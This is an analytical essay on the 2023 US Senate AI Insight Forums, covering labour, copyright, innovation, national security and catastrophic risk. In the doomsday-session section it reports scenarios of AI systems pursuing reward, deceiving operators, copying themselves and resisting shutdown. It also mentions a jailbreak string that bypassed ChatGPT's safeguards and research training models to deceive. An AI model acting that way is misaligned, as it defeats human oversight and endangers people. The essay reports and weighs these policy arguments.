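Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, did not think anyone could predict what AI would do to employment. In Korinek (2023), *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, he set out three possibilities and gave each a probability of at least 10 percent:

- AI turns out like electricity or the steam engine, automating some tasks and creating others.
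- AI matches people at all work in about 20 years.
- AI can do all cognitive work within five years, so office workers lose their jobs before manual workers do.

Economists who expect new jobs to replace the old ones rely on two centuries of experience. Korinek replied that every new job so far has combined abilities people already had, so once machines have all of those abilities, they can do the new jobs too. Wages for cognitive work would then tend to fall towards the cost of running the AI. Some jobs would survive because people prefer a human or want to keep control of AI systems, but he doubted there would be enough of them to keep wages up.

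This argument connects the unions' concern with the catastrophic-risk camp's. Korinek shared Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast of very capable AI, but the disaster he described was mass impoverishment. He told the senators that aligning AI with human goals had to include protecting people's livelihoods.

It is also a serious problem for the unions, although Korinek didn't say so. Workers can bargain because their employer needs them. A hotel strike works as long as only people can clean the rooms, but a union would have little to threaten employers with if machines could do everything its members did. Bargaining is therefore a good remedy for Korinek's first possibility and a poor one for the other two.

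Korinek proposed a "seed" basic income. The government would start by paying everyone a token amount, mainly to build the payment system, and the payments would grow automatically if AI began to replace workers on a large scale. He opposed starting with a large basic income because existing welfare programmes target need better and cost less. He also wanted a commission to study the possibilities, and a detailed plan from the Treasury and the health department within a year. The plan was a low-cost precaution, but it left the commission and the departments to answer the hardest question, which was where the money would come from once wages shrank.

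Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, took a similar view. In *Patrick Gaspard's Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (2023), he quoted Sam Altman's prediction that jobs would "definitely" go away and allowed that it might be marketing hype, but thought the country should prepare anyway. Atkinson dismissed the five-year forecast by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared such predictions to seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drives. AI's progress since then has made that comparison look much weaker, but the effect on employment remains uncertain.

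The two camps have since agreed on some points. In 2026 the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI laws. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, later signed the 2026 letter, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

### Actors, studios and news

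The seventh forum, on November 29, was partly about who controls creative work. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, asked for a federal property right in a person's voice and likeness. He endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a draft bill against making computer-generated copies of performers without their consent.

The union had just spent much of the year on strike, and its new contract with the studios gave members substantial control over their digital replicas. Crabtree-Ireland still wanted a law because a contract binds only the companies that sign it and can't stop a stranger from cloning an actor's voice at home.

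Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association told Miller that Congress could legitimately consider protecting performers from being replaced without their permission, but had to write the law carefully and narrowly. The First Amendment was the obstacle, as it was for labels on political advertisements. The association argued that forcing studios to label film scenes "MADE WITH AI" could amount to compelled speech.

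This objection to labels is reasonable, but it is a weak argument against the right the actors wanted, since Congress could require consent for replicas without requiring labels. Films about real people are harder to deal with. A politician might use the right to block a satire if there were no exceptions, but a broad exception might let a studio recreate an actor without paying. Sheffner said the association was working with the sponsors' staff on stronger First Amendment protections, so the two sides were arguing mostly about exceptions.

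Jon Schleuss, the president of the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, said AI companies had copied nearly everything on news websites to train their models, against the sites' terms of service. He said nobody knew the full extent because the companies did not disclose what they used. The companies relied on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Cynthia Rudin questioned whether they needed so much material. She told the forum that the companies might say they couldn't train their models without it, but that perhaps they just didn't know how.

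News publishers and broadcasters, which employ the union's members, shared Schleuss's complaint but opposed the union on other matters. Salaam, whose union includes the NewsGuild, accused the newspaper company Gannett of using AI to write stories under the names of invented authors. Stronger copyright would not fix that, and money from licensing articles to AI companies would normally go to the publisher, so journalists would have to bargain for a share. Schleuss also asked for a tax credit for hiring and keeping local reporters, which would help journalists more directly.

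### Was labour the likeliest party divide?

Shortly before the seventh forum, Todd Young told an Axios event that he had expected more disagreement over government's role and over protecting workers from AI. He still thought the parties were most likely to divide over labour. Miller treated the dispute over copyright and likeness as a sign that Young was right, but that dispute was between unions and companies, and the NO FAKES Act had two sponsors from each party.

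Young's prediction fits bargaining law much better. Almost everyone at the workforce forum supported training, and nobody had to give up power to agree that employers should listen to workers. The PRO Act would have shifted power from employers to unions, and hardly any Republicans supported it. At the end of the forum, Schumer said workers should be "front and center" in the development of AI. His three main conclusions were that government should set guardrails against displacement and protect workers' rights, pay for scientific and technical training, and welcome skilled immigrants. He did not mention collective bargaining. In its summary, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group recorded only that some participants wanted employers to consult workers.

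The unions had asked for more than consultation because an employer can consult its workers and then ignore them. Some unions later sought protections elsewhere, and by April 2026 National Nurses United was promoting a California bill that would protect health workers from retaliation for questioning AI.

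## The case for innovation and for staying ahead of China

The unions wanted Congress to restrict what employers could do. The investors and economists in the innovation camp, who spoke at the second forum on October 24, mostly wanted the government to spend more on research, admit more foreign scientists and issue permits faster.

### What the investors and economists wanted

John Doerr, the chair of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, thought the United States was at a "tipping point". He wrote in *Written Statement by John Doerr* (2023) that American investment in AI in 2022 was three times China's. He worried more about the number of venture capital deals, because the United States had twice as many as China in 2022 but only 1.3 times as many in the first half of 2023. This is weak evidence that China was catching up, because it covers six months and counts small and large deals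 equally.

Doerr's best examples of AI's benefits came from medicine. Researchers in Massachusetts had built a tool to detect lung cancer before a tumour showed up on a scan, and software in more than 1,500 hospitals helped doctors spot strokes and other diseases early. To produce more such benefits, he asked Congress to fund research, provide free or cheap computing power to universities and small companies, and give a green card to every foreign student who completed a graduate degree in computer science. Immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of the 43 top American AI companies.

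He also opposed proposals to tighten antitrust rules, because far more startups sell themselves to another company than go public. This was his most self-interested request, since venture capital firms profit from those sales, and a large company that buys a startup may be removing a future competitor.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, also put immigration first. In a newspaper column outlining what he told the forum, Cowen (2023) argued that AI would speed up science and that slow government would then become a bigger obstacle. If AI doubled or tripled the number of candidate drugs, for example, drug regulators would need to work faster. He wanted science funders to give their managers more freedom to take risks, as the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, does, and he wanted quicker permits for chip factories. He also wrote that the United States might never match China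 in raw computing power. This was an odd concession, since Washington had been restricting China's access to the best AI chips for a year.

Cowen opposed licensing AI services "at the moment". He preferred to have existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, and accepted that this would sometimes mean more regulation. For medical advice from an AI system, he suggested "user beware", as when people search for their symptoms online. That might be reasonable for someone asking a chatbot at home, but it would not help a hospital patient who doesn't know that software is assessing them.

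Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, was the most combative guest. A week earlier he had published a manifesto arguing that AI might save lives, so a pause that led to preventable deaths would be "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Schumer was listening to him. Miller thought the manifesto appeared to equate regulation with murder, although the quoted passage is only about a pause.

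The accusation has problems even in that narrower form. The signatories of the March letter wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have affected a specialised tool for detecting lung cancer. Andreessen also counts the people AI might save but not those it might kill. Someone who expected advanced AI to cause mass death could accuse him of the same thing for opposing a pause.

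### "Transformational" and "sustainable" innovation

Schumer wanted the session to cover safeguards too, so he described them as a type of innovation. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight*, delivered the week before, he told the Senate that "transformational" innovation would unlock cures, improve education and strengthen national security, while "sustainable" innovation meant the guardrails that would reduce AI's risks. In his closing remarks at the forum, he said sustainable innovation included addressing job loss, racial and gender bias, and the danger of AI going "off the rails altogether." He wanted a balance between the two types.

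This was clever politics, since a senator who disliked regulation could still support innovation. But it put the civil-rights groups, the unions and the people worried about extinction in the same half of the agenda, and it made safeguards look like a burden to accept in exchange for the exciting half.

Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office and led its work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", did not accept the split. She told Miller that all innovation needed to be transformational because "the status quo is not sustainable". She wanted public investment to produce AI that helped with problems such as climate change and unequal healthcare, and she saw fairness as part of what would make the technology new.

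In her written *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Nelson (2023) argued that the lack of regulation was "handcuffing innovation". She said small businesses were cautious and researchers did not know where to focus because nobody knew what the rules would be. She pointed out that the Clean Air Act had encouraged carmakers to use catalytic converters, and that aviation rules had led to quieter planes.

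These examples show that a rule can lead to inventions that reduce the harm it targets, but not that it speeds up other inventions, which the investors cared about. Exhaust fumes and engine noise are also much easier for regulators to measure than the fairness of an AI system.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the same blueprint, had a better argument. In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023), he recalled growing up in a town where cars, carts and pedestrians shared roads with hardly any lanes, which slowed everyone down. Company executives had told him that they would lose out if they adopted careful practices before their competitors did, and that they were waiting to see what Washington would require. A law that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. He also gave examples of work on harms that had proved useful elsewhere, such as methods for explaining an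 AI system's decisions, which scientists had used to make discoveries in chemistry and cosmology.

Derrick Johnson, the president of the civil-rights organisation NAACP, was more concerned with what government agencies were already doing. In his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (Johnson, 2023), he described an FBI fingerprint database that includes people who were arrested but never convicted. Black men are overrepresented in it because of over-policing, and it is widely used for background checks. Some public housing authorities were also using facial recognition to monitor residents' visitors. Johnson wanted federal oversight and regular, independently verified audits. More research money would not have solved either problem, because the agencies already had the technology and needed rules for using it.

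### Tegmark's case for limits

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, brought the catastrophic-risk frame into this session. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, divided AI into three categories:

- Narrow systems do one task or work in one field.
- Controllable general-purpose systems do many tasks about as well as the brightest people, and may do better in some fields.
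- Uncontrollable systems, or superintelligence, far exceed people at almost everything.

Tegmark argued that the country could get nearly all of AI's benefits from the first two categories, and that companies were racing to build the third because of investors and profit. Doerr's statement supports his point about the benefits. The cancer, stroke and eye-disease tools were all narrow systems, and Doerr's other main example, a tutoring chatbot, was a general-purpose system that people could control.

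Tegmark was less convincing when he wrote that the AI systems of 2023 could already provide nearly all the benefits anyone had imagined. Later models have done scientific and programming work that those systems could not. This does not refute his larger claim, because a much better model can still belong to the second category. He also wrote that superintelligence was uncontrollable "by definition", which assumes an answer to the most important question, whether it can be controlled. Yet elsewhere in the statement he allowed for licensing such systems once developers were certain they could control them, so he apparently thought control might be possible.

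He mainly proposed requiring developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, and of narrow systems for high-risk uses such as power grids, to get an independent audit and a licence before releasing them. The developer would have to prove the system was safe. Companies would also have to register large purchases of computing power and large training runs, and a new federal authority would oversee general-purpose AI. Auditors would consider whether a developer should publish a model's trained parameters.

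Tegmark cited the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to persuade an audience that cared about innovation. He blamed poor oversight for the partial meltdown and said that the United States then approved no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. He argued that early regulation of AI could prevent a disaster that would turn the public against the whole technology.

Tegmark's comparison is useful but supports his case less than he suggested. A federal commission was already regulating nuclear plants in 1979, and orders for new reactors had been falling for several years because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity. Tegmark also wrote that the measures after the accident made new plants too expensive, so Andreessen could use the same history as a warning about regulation.

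The guests did not discuss any of this for long. FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023) quotes Tegmark as saying that he was the only one who really raised existential risk, and that another speaker explicitly said they shouldn't talk about it. According to Henshall (2023), he compared the experience to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians ignore an approaching comet. Both reports rely on Tegmark for this, but nobody else who spoke to the press described a long discussion of extinction. In her statement, Nelson also rejected the call for a pause that Tegmark was best known for, writing, "So now is not the time to pause."

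### Agreement on money

Schumer held another show of hands, this time on whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding, and Venkatasubramanian told Henshall that every hand went up. Guests who raised their hands for "significant" funding had not necessarily agreed to an amount, but later accounts were more specific. The next day, Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan* that "just about everybody" saw $32 billion as a minimum. By May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was writing that all the attendees had endorsed the spending levels of the National Security Commission on AI, which had proposed that figure in 2021.

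Two of the few people who attended more than one forum, Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, had been the commission's chair and executive director.

Many guests brought up the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and supports scientific research. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Miller that Schumer seemed to think of the forums as AI's version of that law. Schumer and Young had started both efforts, then relied on committees to develop the bills. Schumer believed the law had allowed the United States to match, or perhaps exceed, China's investment in chips.

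As a model for AI legislation, the law suited the spending half of Schumer's agenda much better than the regulatory half. It offered companies subsidies with conditions attached, and they could decline the offer, whereas a compulsory audit or licensing rule would give them no such choice. The spending was also incomplete, because Congress had authorised many of the law's research programmes without appropriating the money for them, which takes a separate vote. Schumer and Doerr both wanted Congress to provide the missing money.

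### The argument from China

Schumer told the Senate that many speakers had warned of China becoming the world's largest economy and setting authoritarian values for AI if it took the lead. He also told reporters that the United States was ahead but "the gap is narrowing", according to The Hill's *Schumer*.

Leading in AI would probably bring a country economic and military power, but that doesn't settle how much it should regulate. People cited China to argue for both more regulation and less. In April, Schumer had treated China's draft AI rules as a reason for the United States to write its own. Nelson wanted the United States to set international standards before other countries did.

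Rounds worried that strict American rules could drive AI development to the country's adversaries, just as he predicted the European Union's AI Act would "chase AI development to the United States", according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. Export controls on chips would make it hard for an American company to move its most advanced work to China. The more realistic danger is that rules would slow American companies down while Chinese ones continued, though that depends on the rule. A long halt to training could end the American lead, but testing mortgage software for discrimination would not.

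Tegmark answered that Americans could lose their security and possibly their lives if they won a race to build uncontrollable systems. This is a good reason not to want such systems, but it leaves open what to do if China builds them anyway. His statement proposed no agreement with Beijing, which is surprising because Musk had told the first forum that China's leaders had their own reasons to fear superintelligence.

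### The national-security forum

China dominated the agenda of the ninth forum, on December 6. In opening remarks of about 450 words, Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times. He asked how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could buy the most advanced AI, how the government could help startups that work on national security, and what would happen if adversaries got ahead. He did not ask what could go wrong when American agencies used AI. He mentioned civil rights only when listing the guests' areas of expertise.

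Schumer led the first part of the discussion himself, on innovation and competition with China. He began by asking Schmidt about developing AI for defence and intelligence to keep the American advantage. Miller's sources said Schmidt and most of the other industry guests responded by asking for more government funding. The group spent little time on whether increasing military spending on AI was wise or what the dangers might be.

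At the end, Schumer announced three areas of consensus: that the United States benefited from its lead in AI, that the government had to invest more in the defence AI industry, and that nobody could ignore competition with China. He had made the first and third points in his opening remarks in almost the same words, so his staff had probably drafted them before the guests spoke. Some guests may well have agreed with all three, but the list is poor evidence of what they concluded from the discussion.

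Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, told Axios that funding for defence AI should rise "dramatically", to one percent of the Pentagon's budget, or more than $8 billion a year. Companies also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys technology. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who runs a consulting firm, told Miller that they wanted it to become a better customer for their products. She said the guests had also discussed faster security clearances and a digital academy to train government technologists.

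Flournoy thought the companies' critics were more worried than they needed to be, because responsible use was a condition for everything else and nobody wanted to adopt AI "willy nilly". Matthew Biggs, whose union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers, represents many federal employees, used the same phrase about the money. He wanted strict oversight of any new spending and a human involved in every national-security decision. He also wanted the government to keep its core capabilities in-house rather than contract them out. That would protect his members' jobs, but it would also keep engineers at the Pentagon who could help it judge suppliers' claims instead of taking them on trust.

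### Exemptions for security agencies

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center had a different objection, which was that the government was writing safeguards for its own use of AI but exempting the agencies that could do some of the most serious harm with it.

Many federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI. The Brennan Center's statement, which Miller summarised, listed exemptions for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, sensitive law-enforcement information and "national security systems". Some exemptions came from the Advancing American AI Act and others from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The ACLU called this a "two-tiered approach". The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security had published principles for responsible AI, but these were voluntary.

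Patrick Toomey of the ACLU wanted Congress to act before flawed systems became entrenched. People harmed by an intelligence agency's software would have even more trouble proving it than a rejected borrower, because lenders have to explain a refusal, while an agency may never tell someone that its software marked them as suspicious.

Some secrecy is necessary, because a public inventory could show an adversary what the military can do. But agencies could still keep a classified inventory and share it with the congressional intelligence committees, and inspectors with security clearances could check whether the agencies had tested their systems. The exemptions mattered more because the industry guests wanted the government to buy much more AI for these agencies.

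### Why both parties could support this frame

Senators could accept most of what the innovation camp wanted without requiring companies to do anything. Taxpayers in general would bear the cost, so nobody at either forum had a strong reason to oppose it, and even Biggs objected mainly to the lack of oversight. Democrats could point to research and to investment in communities that the technology industry had neglected, and Republicans to defence and China.

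People in the other camps also supported public funding. Venkatasubramanian backed the same national computing resource for researchers as Doerr, because it would let people outside the largest companies compete. Tegmark wanted more federal funding for AI safety research. A larger research budget could include something for each of them, but a licensing law would have forced senators to choose between Tegmark and Andreessen.

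The hosts' bill from that October, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, was similarly undemanding. It would have set up a programme to reward people who find security flaws and required reports on subjects such as military AI and regulation in the financial sector.

Bills that put duties on companies could attract sponsors from both parties too. On the day of the second forum, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill requiring labels on AI-generated content. But such a bill gives the companies it covers a reason to lobby against it.

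The parts of the innovation agenda that cost little money were often harder to pass. Almost everyone who discussed immigration at the second forum wanted to admit more skilled workers, but Congress had argued about immigration for decades. Defence spending had a more reliable route through the annual defence bill. Congress was due to release the bill's text on the evening of the ninth forum, probably with some AI provisions. "It's not going to be enough," Rounds told Axios, but he expected to start with AI again every year.

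## The December session on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum took place on the morning of December 6, just before the national-security session, and ran from 10:30 to 12:30, according to The Hill. Catastrophic risk had come up only briefly at earlier forums. This time it was the main subject, and the 17 guests disagreed sharply about it:

- Two worked for leading AI developers: Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness.
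- Five came from other companies and investment firms: Andrew Ng of AI Fund, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, Robert Playter of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, Vijay Balasubramaniyan of the voice-security company Pindrop, and Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific.
- Four were academics: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the data scientist Renée Cummings, and Alexander Titus of the University of Southern California.
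- Six came from non-profits, think tanks and the labour movement: Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Janet Haven of Data & Society, Okezue Bell of Fidutam, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO.

Schumer and Young led the first hour, on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led the second, on solutions. In his opening statement, Schumer mentioned the pause letter and asked the guests to discuss the dangers in "concrete and sober terms", without causing panic. He asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen, how many more breakthroughs it would take to get from ChatGPT to superintelligence, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of AGI.

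Schumer was tired of hearing AI compared to fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons, and asked for new metaphors. The guests had already submitted written statements that used many of the old ones. Schumer used some dramatic language himself, saying that people might see a superintelligent AI as a "digital god".

### Estimating p(doom)

Schumer began by asking each guest for a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI in thirty seconds or less, according to Miller. A p(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe, and p(hope) is presumably the chance that it turns out well. One participant told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal" and that the answers varied widely, with some people declining to give one. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't share his own number.

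The question itself probably caused some of the spread. Thirty seconds is not long enough for a guest to explain whether "doom" means extinction or any great disaster, whether the estimate covers ten years or a hundred, or whether it assumes that someone will build AGI. A person who thinks AGI would be very dangerous but doubts that anyone will build it soon could honestly answer 60 percent or 1 percent.

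Bourgon told Miller that his number was somewhere in the double digits, but he didn't think it was useful to be exact. Whether the odds were those of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette (about 17 percent), he would find them "unacceptably high". The highest of these is three times the lowest, but that difference matters much less to someone deciding whether to take the risk at all than it would to an insurer setting a price.

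Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that the threat was "a decision problem" because people are deciding what will happen, not predicting the weather.

Suppose two experts agree that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if Congress does nothing and 2 percent if it makes developers prove that their systems are safe. One thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Congress will pass the law, so her p(doom) is 11 percent. The other is 90 percent sure that it will pass, so his p(doom) is 3.8 percent (90 percent of 2, plus 10 percent of 20). Their estimates differ only because they disagree about Congress. A senator who heard 3.8 percent might decide that the law was unnecessary and help defeat it, which would raise the risk to 20 percent.

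A senator would learn more from the 18-point difference the law makes, and could compare it with what the law would cost. But answering Russell's objection still requires estimating probabilities, one for each policy instead of a single figure. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny under both policies will still see no reason to act.

### How people might lose control

*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) is very pessimistic. Bourgon expected developers to build systems that beat people at most cognitive tasks soon, potentially within a few years. He saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, since chess programs had gone far past it.

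Bourgon also argued that nobody understands these systems, because developers "grow" them from data and anyone who looks inside finds trillions of numbers. Aligning an AI, which means making it want what people want, would require a much deeper understanding, and MIRI thought the research might take generations. Bourgon added that an AI could destroy people without hating them, just as humans have wiped out many species whose interests conflicted with human goals.

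Bourgon concluded that extinction was the most likely outcome if someone built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. This sounds more certain than a p(doom) "in the double digits", but the two are compatible if he saw some chance that people would solve alignment first or wait. Many people agreed that nobody understands the systems. That is a good reason to be unsure what a future system will do, but it isn't enough to show that extinction is the most likely result. His comparison with other species supports his conclusion only a little, because those species had no part in making humans, whereas people train AI systems and can test them.

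Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, went into more detail about how an AI could end up with harmful goals:

- Someone could deliberately tell a powerful system to put its own survival first. Bengio thought this should be a crime.
- Developers could try to build in safety limits and fail. Researchers had already found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including how to build weapons.
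- Developers can't write human morality down as a formula, so they reward behaviour they like and penalise behaviour they don't. They can't check which goals the system learns from this. It might come to value the reward itself and take control from its operators to keep the rewards coming.

A system with such goals would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, perhaps by deceiving them or copying itself around the world. Bengio also described a slower loss of control, without a rebellion, in which companies and governments hand more decisions to AI because their competitors do, and checking its work becomes too expensive. He admitted that nobody can be very confident about dangers that researchers haven't reproduced in a laboratory, but said all the academic work he knew of suggested that catastrophe was a distinct possibility.

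In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell compared the problem of choosing an AI system's goal to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Social media companies gave their algorithms the goal of maximising clicks, and the algorithms learned to manipulate people. A more intelligent system with a badly chosen goal could also resist interference. Russell thought language models were worse in one way, because they learn by imitating people and might pick up human goals that no developer chose or can detect. AI systems wouldn't need robot bodies to do damage, since they could already send emails, order synthetic DNA and hire people.

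The social media example makes the argument easier to believe because it starts with an existing harm. But the companies could have changed their algorithms or switched them off at any time, so the example is evidence of badly chosen goals rather than lost control.

### What developers would have to prove

Bengio and Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, as drug companies must with new medicines. Russell wanted the proof before release, and Bengio wanted it before full training as well, at least for systems that could be catastrophically dangerous. Bourgon thought nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe.

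The timing matters because a dangerous system might escape from a laboratory or be stolen before the company tried to release it. But it's hard to prove anything about a system that doesn't exist yet, so Bengio suggested using computing power as a rough guide to which planned systems needed the most scrutiny.

Russell acknowledged that "safe" was too vague for a law, so he proposed minimum "red lines". A developer would have to prove that its system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information, or defame real people. If a system crossed a line, regulators would take it off the market.

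The rule on defamation would have been the hardest to meet in 2023, because chatbots sometimes invented damaging claims about real people. Russell saw strict rules as a useful way to force companies to do the research needed to make AI predictable, but senators would have had to be willing to ban ChatGPT in the meantime.

Russell wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and to contain code that let a regulator shut it down. In the same statement, he wrote that it was "trivially easy" to remove the safeguards from such models, and someone who can do that can presumably remove the shutdown code too.

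Bengio also wanted regulators to have an off-switch, partly because a company might be making too much money from a dangerous system to turn it off. He worried that even a perfectly controlled AI could help a government or company dominate everyone else, so he proposed several publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies. If one laboratory's AI went rogue or fell into the wrong hands, the others could help defend against it. But the plan would also add more organisations building the systems he feared. Bengio warned against starting a race, and his plan would work only if the laboratories cooperated better than companies do.

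Bourgon asked for a new office with the power to license the most advanced AI development. Until the office existed, companies could test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could stop development in an emergency. He also wanted a registry of advanced chips that recorded each chip's location, owner and purpose.

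Unlike Max Tegmark at the second forum, Bourgon had a plan for other countries. The United States would lead a coalition whose members agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists thought it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips away from countries outside it. The most powerful chips would be kept in a few monitored clusters, with no exceptions for any government or military. This would be very hard, since China would have to join or remain unable to make enough advanced chips of its own. At the next forum, by contrast, most of the industry guests asked the government to spend more on military AI.

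### What the AI companies offered

The two AI developers asked much less of Congress. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) did not think the systems of 2023 posed an "imminent concern", but he expected much more powerful ones. Researchers had found that models improved predictably with size and training data, and developers could still spend much more on them. Kaplan worried that it would be hard to control systems nearly as intelligent and aware of their surroundings as their designers. He also expected rapid progress to disrupt jobs and the balance of power between countries.

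In September, Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, loosely modelled on the government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. The policy required stronger evidence of safety for models that could be more dangerous. If Anthropic's safety work fell behind, it would have to pause training more powerful models. Kaplan hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that lawmakers could learn from them.

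Some of Anthropic's research was also relevant to Bengio's worry about untested dangers. Kaplan described training small models to deceive people, so that researchers could study the behaviour in systems too weak to do much harm. They could then measure how it changed in larger models and perhaps predict when it would become dangerous.

*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) described OpenAI's plan to measure four kinds of risk: personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mądry's team would also look for dangers nobody had thought of yet. If the results passed certain thresholds, OpenAI would change how it secured, developed or released its models. Mądry wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements, which would answer a common complaint from sceptics, at least about dangers that testers can detect.

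Neither Kaplan nor Mądry asked Congress to make these policies compulsory. Bourgon thought voluntary promises were too new to prevent a catastrophe, and that the potential profit from more capable models gave companies an almost insurmountable incentive to keep developing them. A company can also rearrange its safety staff whenever it likes. OpenAI later reassigned Mądry, and by December 2025 it was looking for a new head of preparedness, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The public has no say in such decisions when a policy is voluntary, though these changes don't show that OpenAI's testing got worse.

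### The sceptics

Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, saw no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. He wanted to regulate applications, such as medical devices and lending software, but not the underlying technology. He wrote that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power equipment in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments regulate weapons rather than motors, and Ng thought judging an AI model by the computing power that went into it was as mistaken as regulating motors would be.

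The comparison works for a model that does only what its users want, but not for the systems Bengio described, which would make their own plans. Such a system could get better at deceiving its owner as it became more powerful, and a motor could not. Ng also proposed stricter rules for products with more users. That makes sense for misinformation, since a chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more of it than one with 100, but less sense for biological weapons, where one user could be enough.

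Ng then showed how he would estimate the risk of an AI takeover over the next 100 years. One of the top AI systems would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, which he gave a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. Other leading systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the first system would have to gain the means to kill everyone (also less than 1 in 100). Multiplied together, these give a risk of less than 1 in 10 million. Ng presented the calculation as an illustration and accepted that people could dispute his assumptions.

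Splitting a vague fear into steps is a good idea, but the answer depends almost entirely on the numbers used. With chances of 10, 50 and 10 percent, the same method gives 1 in 200, which is 50,000 times Ng's result. Those chances are no better supported than Ng's. It's also wrong to treat the steps as unrelated. If one system has a harmful goal because nobody knows how to instil good ones, other systems built the same way may have the same problem and be less likely to raise the alarm. Ng's calculation also leaves out Bengio's slower scenario, in which there is no rogue system to catch.

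Ng wanted the government to do such estimates properly, and asked for more money for NIST and the Department of Energy. Bourgon, the most worried guest, also suggested more funding for NIST to study dangerous capabilities. Ng was one of the least worried, but the two were quite close at least on research money.

On biological weapons, Ng pointed out that advice from a chatbot doesn't replace laboratory skills, just as advice on winning an Olympic medal doesn't make someone an athlete. He expected an early warning if that changed, because drug companies would first use AI to create many cures quickly and cheaply. This may be too optimistic, because a new medicine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe, work in patients and get through clinical trials.

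*Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) went further and described "AI doomerism" as a danger. Casado argued that people were predicting the end of humanity with little or no data, and that the resulting rules could stifle startups and help China. He was right that much of the case that humans could lose control of AI was theoretical.

But Casado himself falsely told the senators that the AI industry had "solved" the black-box problem, meaning that people could now explain how models reached their conclusions. Russell and Bourgon wrote the opposite in their statements for the same forum, and Kaplan, whose company was working on the problem, called it "very difficult". Casado later admitted that his claim was false.

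In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar compared fears about AI to fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started in 2008, some people worried that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and serious physicists had discussed related possibilities, but nothing of the kind happened. When Schumer asked for her p(doom), Omaar said it was about the same as her estimate for other hypothetical, unproven risks. She also disliked the phrase "God-like AI" because she thought religious language made it harder to discuss the risks sensibly.

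Her example shows that frightening predictions can be wrong. But physicists had strong evidence that the collider was safe, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. AI developers had no comparable evidence, and the heads of several leading companies had signed a statement warning of extinction.

Omaar didn't want Congress to ignore the risk. Besides accidents and misuse, she considered what she called structural disruptions. For example, an AI that located an enemy's nuclear forces could weaken deterrence and make war more likely. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would define AGI, design tests for it and prepare a response in case someone built it. A definition would help anyone drafting a law. But if Bourgon is right, detecting AGI after it has been built would probably be too late.

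### Starting with present harms

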